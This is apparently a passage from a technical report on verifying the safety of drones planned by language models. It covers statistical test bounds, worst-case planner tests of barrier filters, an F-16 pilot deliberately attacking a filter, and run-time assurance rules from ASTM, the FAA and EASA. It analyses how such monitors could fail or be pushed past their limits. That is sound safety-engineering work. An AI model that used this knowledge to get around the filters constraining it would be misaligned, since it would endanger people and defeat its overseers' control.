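Suppose each flight has 1,000 steps and 99.7% of all steps are safe, so flights average 3 unsafe steps. If unsafe flights average 100 unsafe steps each, 3% of flights are unsafe. If they average 10, 30% of flights are unsafe, and if they average 3, every flight is. The per-step score is 99.7% in all three cases. Adding 1,000 steps of uneventful cruising to each flight would raise it to 99.85% without preventing any violations.

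### How many flights are enough

If each flight fails with probability p, the chance that n independent flights all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To support a claim of a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, a test needs about 3,000 flights without a failure. If one flight fails, the test needs about 4,700 flights in total, and if two fail, about 6,300.

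By this measure, the failure-free test results in earlier sections look less impressive. The radar-equipped drone that avoided a ball in all 39 outdoor manoeuvres could still have a failure rate of up to 7.4%. The upper bound is 9.5% for the 30 real flights in which a language model chose the flight style, and 2.7% for Shi and colleagues' 110 simulated flights with their full barrier.

To show by testing alone that it meets commercial aviation's standard of one failure per billion flight hours, a drone would have to fly for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. A claim that failures are that rare must therefore rest mainly on proof, with tests used to check the proof's assumptions.

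When some flights fail, an exact binomial interval gives the range of rates consistent with the result. In SAGE-LLM's first test, the shares of violation-free flights are all multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 flights per method. However, the 90% success rate in the same test doesn't fit 25 flights, while 50 would fit every figure. With 25 flights, SAGE-LLM's 92% is 23 flights without a violation, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 99%. With 50, it runs from 81% to 98%. The best baseline's 80% has an interval of 59% to 93% with 25 flights, so the test doesn't show which of the two is safer.

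The experiment that switched SAGE-LLM's filter on and off is more convincing. Its percentages suggest 20 flights per row. If so, the numbers of violation-free flights were 12 and 18 in one comparison, and 9 and 17 in another. If the filter made no difference, gaps at least this large would occur about 6% and 2% of the time, respectively.

These calculations assume independent flights, and simulated flights often aren't independent. Suppose a team simulates 300 flights in each of 10 layouts, and outcomes within a layout have a correlation of 0.1. The usual correction divides the 3,000 flights by 1 + 299 × 0.1 = 30.9, which leaves the equivalent of 97 independent flights. The upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 3%. Adding layouts would help far more than adding flights in the same ones, but the bound would still apply only to scenes like those tested.

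A good planner rarely needs the safety filter, so test flights give less evidence about the filter itself. If the filter has to prevent a violation in only 5% of 3,000 clean flights, the team has tested it 150 times. The 1-in-1,000 bound holds for the drone with that planner, but the bound on the filter's own failure rate when it is needed is 2%. The 1-in-1,000 bound may not hold with a worse planner, because the drone would need the filter more often.

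### Tests that try to break the claim

A claim that holds "whatever the planner does" should be tested with bad planners. The simplest picks directions at random, but it must hold each direction long enough for the drone to reach obstacles. If it picks a new direction every 0.1 seconds, a drone flying at 3 m/s typically ends up only about 7 metres from its starting point after a minute and may never meet an obstacle. If it holds each direction for 5 seconds, the distance is about 50 metres.

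A worst-case planner tells the drone to fly at full speed toward the nearest obstacle, or into a corner where two constraints conflict. It can also change its command just after each of the filter's checks. A search program can adjust the commands from run to run to minimize the smallest clearance. Mission success will fall sharply in these tests, but if the guarantee is valid, there should be no violations.

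Replacing the planner with a worst-case one also produces test results that stay relevant when the language model changes. Most of the tests in earlier sections used models that newer ones have since overtaken, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemma 3. Their planning results are out of date, and a current model would probably make fewer of the same mistakes. The filter's mathematics still applies because it doesn't depend on the planner.

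To test the timing assumption, the team can add delay until the drone breaks the rule. In the running example, the drone has 3.5 metres of true clearance, brakes at 5 m/s² and is allowed to approach at 5.0 m/s with a delay of 0.2 seconds. If the team doubles the actual delay without changing the value set in the filter, the drone should go up to a metre into the keep-out zone. If it stays outside in every run, the runs probably never reached the worst case, and the lack of violations at 0.2 seconds is weaker evidence than it seems. Sensor tests need to include missing objects and frozen images as well as noisy positions.

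The team should also start some simulated flights in states with no safe command. For example, a drone flying towards the zone at 6.5 m/s from 4 metres away will enter it at 1.5 m/s even if it brakes at once, and stop 23 centimetres inside. If the software instead passes on the planner's command to keep going, the drone enters at 6.5 m/s. Both runs count as violations, so the log should record the speed and depth of each entry as well as the number of violations.

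Finally, the team should repeat the same scenes without the filter. If the drone doesn't collide with or without it, the scenes were too easy to test collision avoidance. Repeating scenes also makes small samples more informative, because the team can focus on the flights whose outcome changed. If eight outcomes changed, and in all eight the drone collided only without the filter, the chance of that result if the filter had no effect is 1 in 256.

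### A pilot attacks the filter on an F-16

One of the best tests of a filter against a hostile planner used a human pilot and no language model. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put a barrier filter on the VISTA, an F-16 fighter modified for testing autonomous flight software. They completed 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, with the pilot deliberately trying to break the limits. As far as they know, nobody had used a barrier-based controller on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft before.

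The filter uses a backup barrier based on a level 180-degree turn, so h is positive if the aircraft could complete the turn without breaking a limit. It blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max\{0,\,h\}} .$$

Blending commands can be safe here because, at the edge of the safe set, the backup command has a weight of 100% and the aircraft follows a command that the proof covers. With β = 1, the weight is 37% at h = 1 and 90% at h = 0.1.

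| Limits under attack | What happened |
|---|---|
| Load factor between 0.2 and 4 g | The measured value overshot the limits by fractions of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | The aircraft stayed within the limits but oscillated mildly near them |
| A geofence | The filter turned the aircraft parallel to the fence and held it there against the pilot's roll commands |
| Geofence, altitude floor and load factor together, for 10 minutes | The fence and the floor held, with slight overshoots in load factor |

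Singletary and colleagues report that the filter met the prescribed constraints in every test, but the measured load factor exceeded its limit. The filter restricted the commanded load factor and modeled the aircraft's response as a simple lag, while the real actuators behave in a more complicated way. They note that a margin below 4 g would fix this. This small error on a well-understood aircraft shows why an assessor should ask for measured values as well as commanded ones.

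The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some test flights. The filter had no constraint against this hazard, and its model left out airspeed. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

For drones, these flights are strong evidence that a barrier filter can withstand a determined operator on a real aircraft. A pilot can feel where the filter is weak and target those spots, which a random planner can't do. The flights provide no evidence about cameras or obstacle detection, because the limits were fixed numbers and lines on a map. With only 14 test points, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 19% even if the points were random and independent, which they weren't. Singletary heads 3Laws, a company that commercialises such technology, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

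The same approach has worked on a quadrotor flown by a person. Singletary and colleagues summarise earlier outdoor tests in which the filter brought a quadrotor flying at more than 100 km/h to a stop before it crossed a virtual fence.

### Harris's requirements for model-controlled drones

Harris (2025), in *Safe Experimentation with LLM-Controlled UAVs*, puts a language model in the pilot's place. Harris used experiments with a small drone to draw up requirements for both parts of the system. The language-model controller has five:

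- Take known no-fly zones, altitude limits and corridors into account when planning.
- Cope when the run-time assurance module refuses a command.
- Output commands in a formal language.
- Keep track of the mission's progress.
- Interpret language within limits that prevent dangerous misunderstandings.

The run-time assurance module also has five:

- Use only recovery manoeuvres with a proof that they bring the drone to a safe state after the type of violation in question.
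- Preserve the mission's objectives where possible.
- Avoid switching so often that it destabilises the drone or becomes a nuisance to the operator.
- Monitor and switch within a bounded time.
- Log every intervention with the constraint that triggered it, and show its status to the operator.

A safety claim should rest only on the second list, because the drone has to stay safe even if the model fails all five of its requirements. The first list matters for finishing the mission. A model that can't handle a blocked command may keep sending it until the battery runs low.

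The second list still needs numerical limits. A ten-second delay is bounded, but it would be too long for the running example, which allows 0.2 seconds. An assessor would also want a maximum number of switches per minute and a list of the violations that each recovery manoeuvre covers.

The evidence behind the requirements is limited. Harris describes four scenarios: restricted zones that apply only at certain times, another aircraft crossing the drone's path, a search directed by the language model, and a narrow air corridor. The module moved the drone east to avoid the other aircraft, and the drone then completed its mission. Harris reports no violations in the other three scenarios but does not say how many runs there were. Harris also leaves verifying the module's components to future work, so the first requirement for the module, a proof for each recovery manoeuvre, still needs evidence.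 Harris is chief technology officer of SAIF Autonomy, the company behind the module.

### The ASTM standard for run-time assurance

The closest thing to an official version of such a list is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards organisation ASTM International. ASTM wrote it mainly for uncrewed aircraft and still lists this edition as active. It applies to any "complex function" that developers haven't built to accepted aviation standards, such as a language-model planner. The standard's own examples include nondeterministic algorithms and artificial intelligence.

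The standard places four trusted components around the complex function. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor checks for unsafe conditions, a recovery function provides a safe alternative, and a switch selects whether the complex function or the recovery function controls the aircraft. The designer must develop these components to the assurance level set by a separate safety assessment. The designer must also measure delays from the sensor to the end of the recovery, and detect failures in the trusted components themselves.

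ASTM also requires the designer to calculate where the protection works. If D_RF is the set of conditions in which at least one recovery function works, and D_M the set in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour, the coverage is their overlap:

$$D_{\text{RTA}} = D_{\text{RF}}\cap D_{\text{M}} .$$

The designer has to ensure that the system operates only in conditions where both the monitor and the recovery function work. For example, if a drone's recovery function can brake in any wind up to 10 m/s but its monitor detects obstacles only in daylight, the drone has no coverage at night.

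Under the standard, SAGE-LLM's language-model fallback couldn't serve as a recovery function without evidence that it meets the required level of assurance. The Arlington system's language model produces the obstacle list, so the list would have to pass the input manager's checks before a recovery function could use it. The standard also treats any violation of the predefined bounds as a failure of the whole system, so the small overshoots on the VISTA would have counted as failures if 4 g had been such a bound.

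A barrier filter fits the standard less clearly. The standard requires exactly one source of output at any time, either the complex function or a recovery function, but a barrier filter adjusts the planner's command, and the VISTA filter mixes two commands. A designer could describe the filter as a recovery function that takes the planner's command as an input, but recovery functions may accept only data that the input manager has validated. The standard states that its architecture is meant to be tailored and won't suit every case, so the designer would have to agree on an interpretation with the aviation authority.

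The standard is attractive for language models partly because designers may upgrade the complex function after certification with as few changes to the approval as possible. An operator could then install a new model without starting certification again. This makes sense only if safety doesn't depend on the model, which the planner-replacement tests check. The standard also warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

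### The FAA and EASA positions

Aviation authorities have not yet settled how to approve such systems. The FAA's first AI roadmap, the 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, states that the industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI. Existing methods require a designer to explain every aspect of a design, which is difficult when a system has learned its task from data. The roadmap keeps the existing safety requirements except where they prove inadequate, and it favours starting with lower-risk uses. Responsibility stays with the designer and the AI developer, not the AI.

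The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which adapts during operation, and calls for separate assurance methods. A language model with fixed parameters on the drone's computer counts as "learned" AI. The label fits less well if the drone calls a remote model that the provider can update at any time, or if the planner adds to its knowledge base between flights. It is also unclear how a drone maker could take responsibility for a general-purpose model that another company trained.

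A roadmap is a plan, so an applicant can't comply with it as they would with a rule. According to Urban Air Mobility News, the FAA expected to issue a policy statement in late 2024 asking applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss certification early. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a research report from June 2026, assesses run-time assurance among other methods and still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems.

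The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has more detailed proposals. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) distinguishes levels of AI by the human user's role. Level 1 AI assists a person. Level 2 AI can decide and act under human oversight, and Level 3 AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time. A language-model drone would be at Level 2 if an operator supervises the flight and at Level 3 if nobody does.

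In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal that would set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, and generative AI is to follow later. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its third concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3. Comments closed on 12 August. EASA's conference paper lists large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at an event that September.

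The conference paper suggests questions that authorities can ask an applicant. Several match the assessor's procedure above, such as what the system must not be used for and whether the tests cover abnormal conditions and edge cases. Others are harder to answer for a language-model drone. For example, EASA asks how the developer selected the training data and whether the data represent the intended use. A drone maker that buys access to a commercial model usually can't answer these questions, and the paper doesn't address whether a verified filter could replace an answer.
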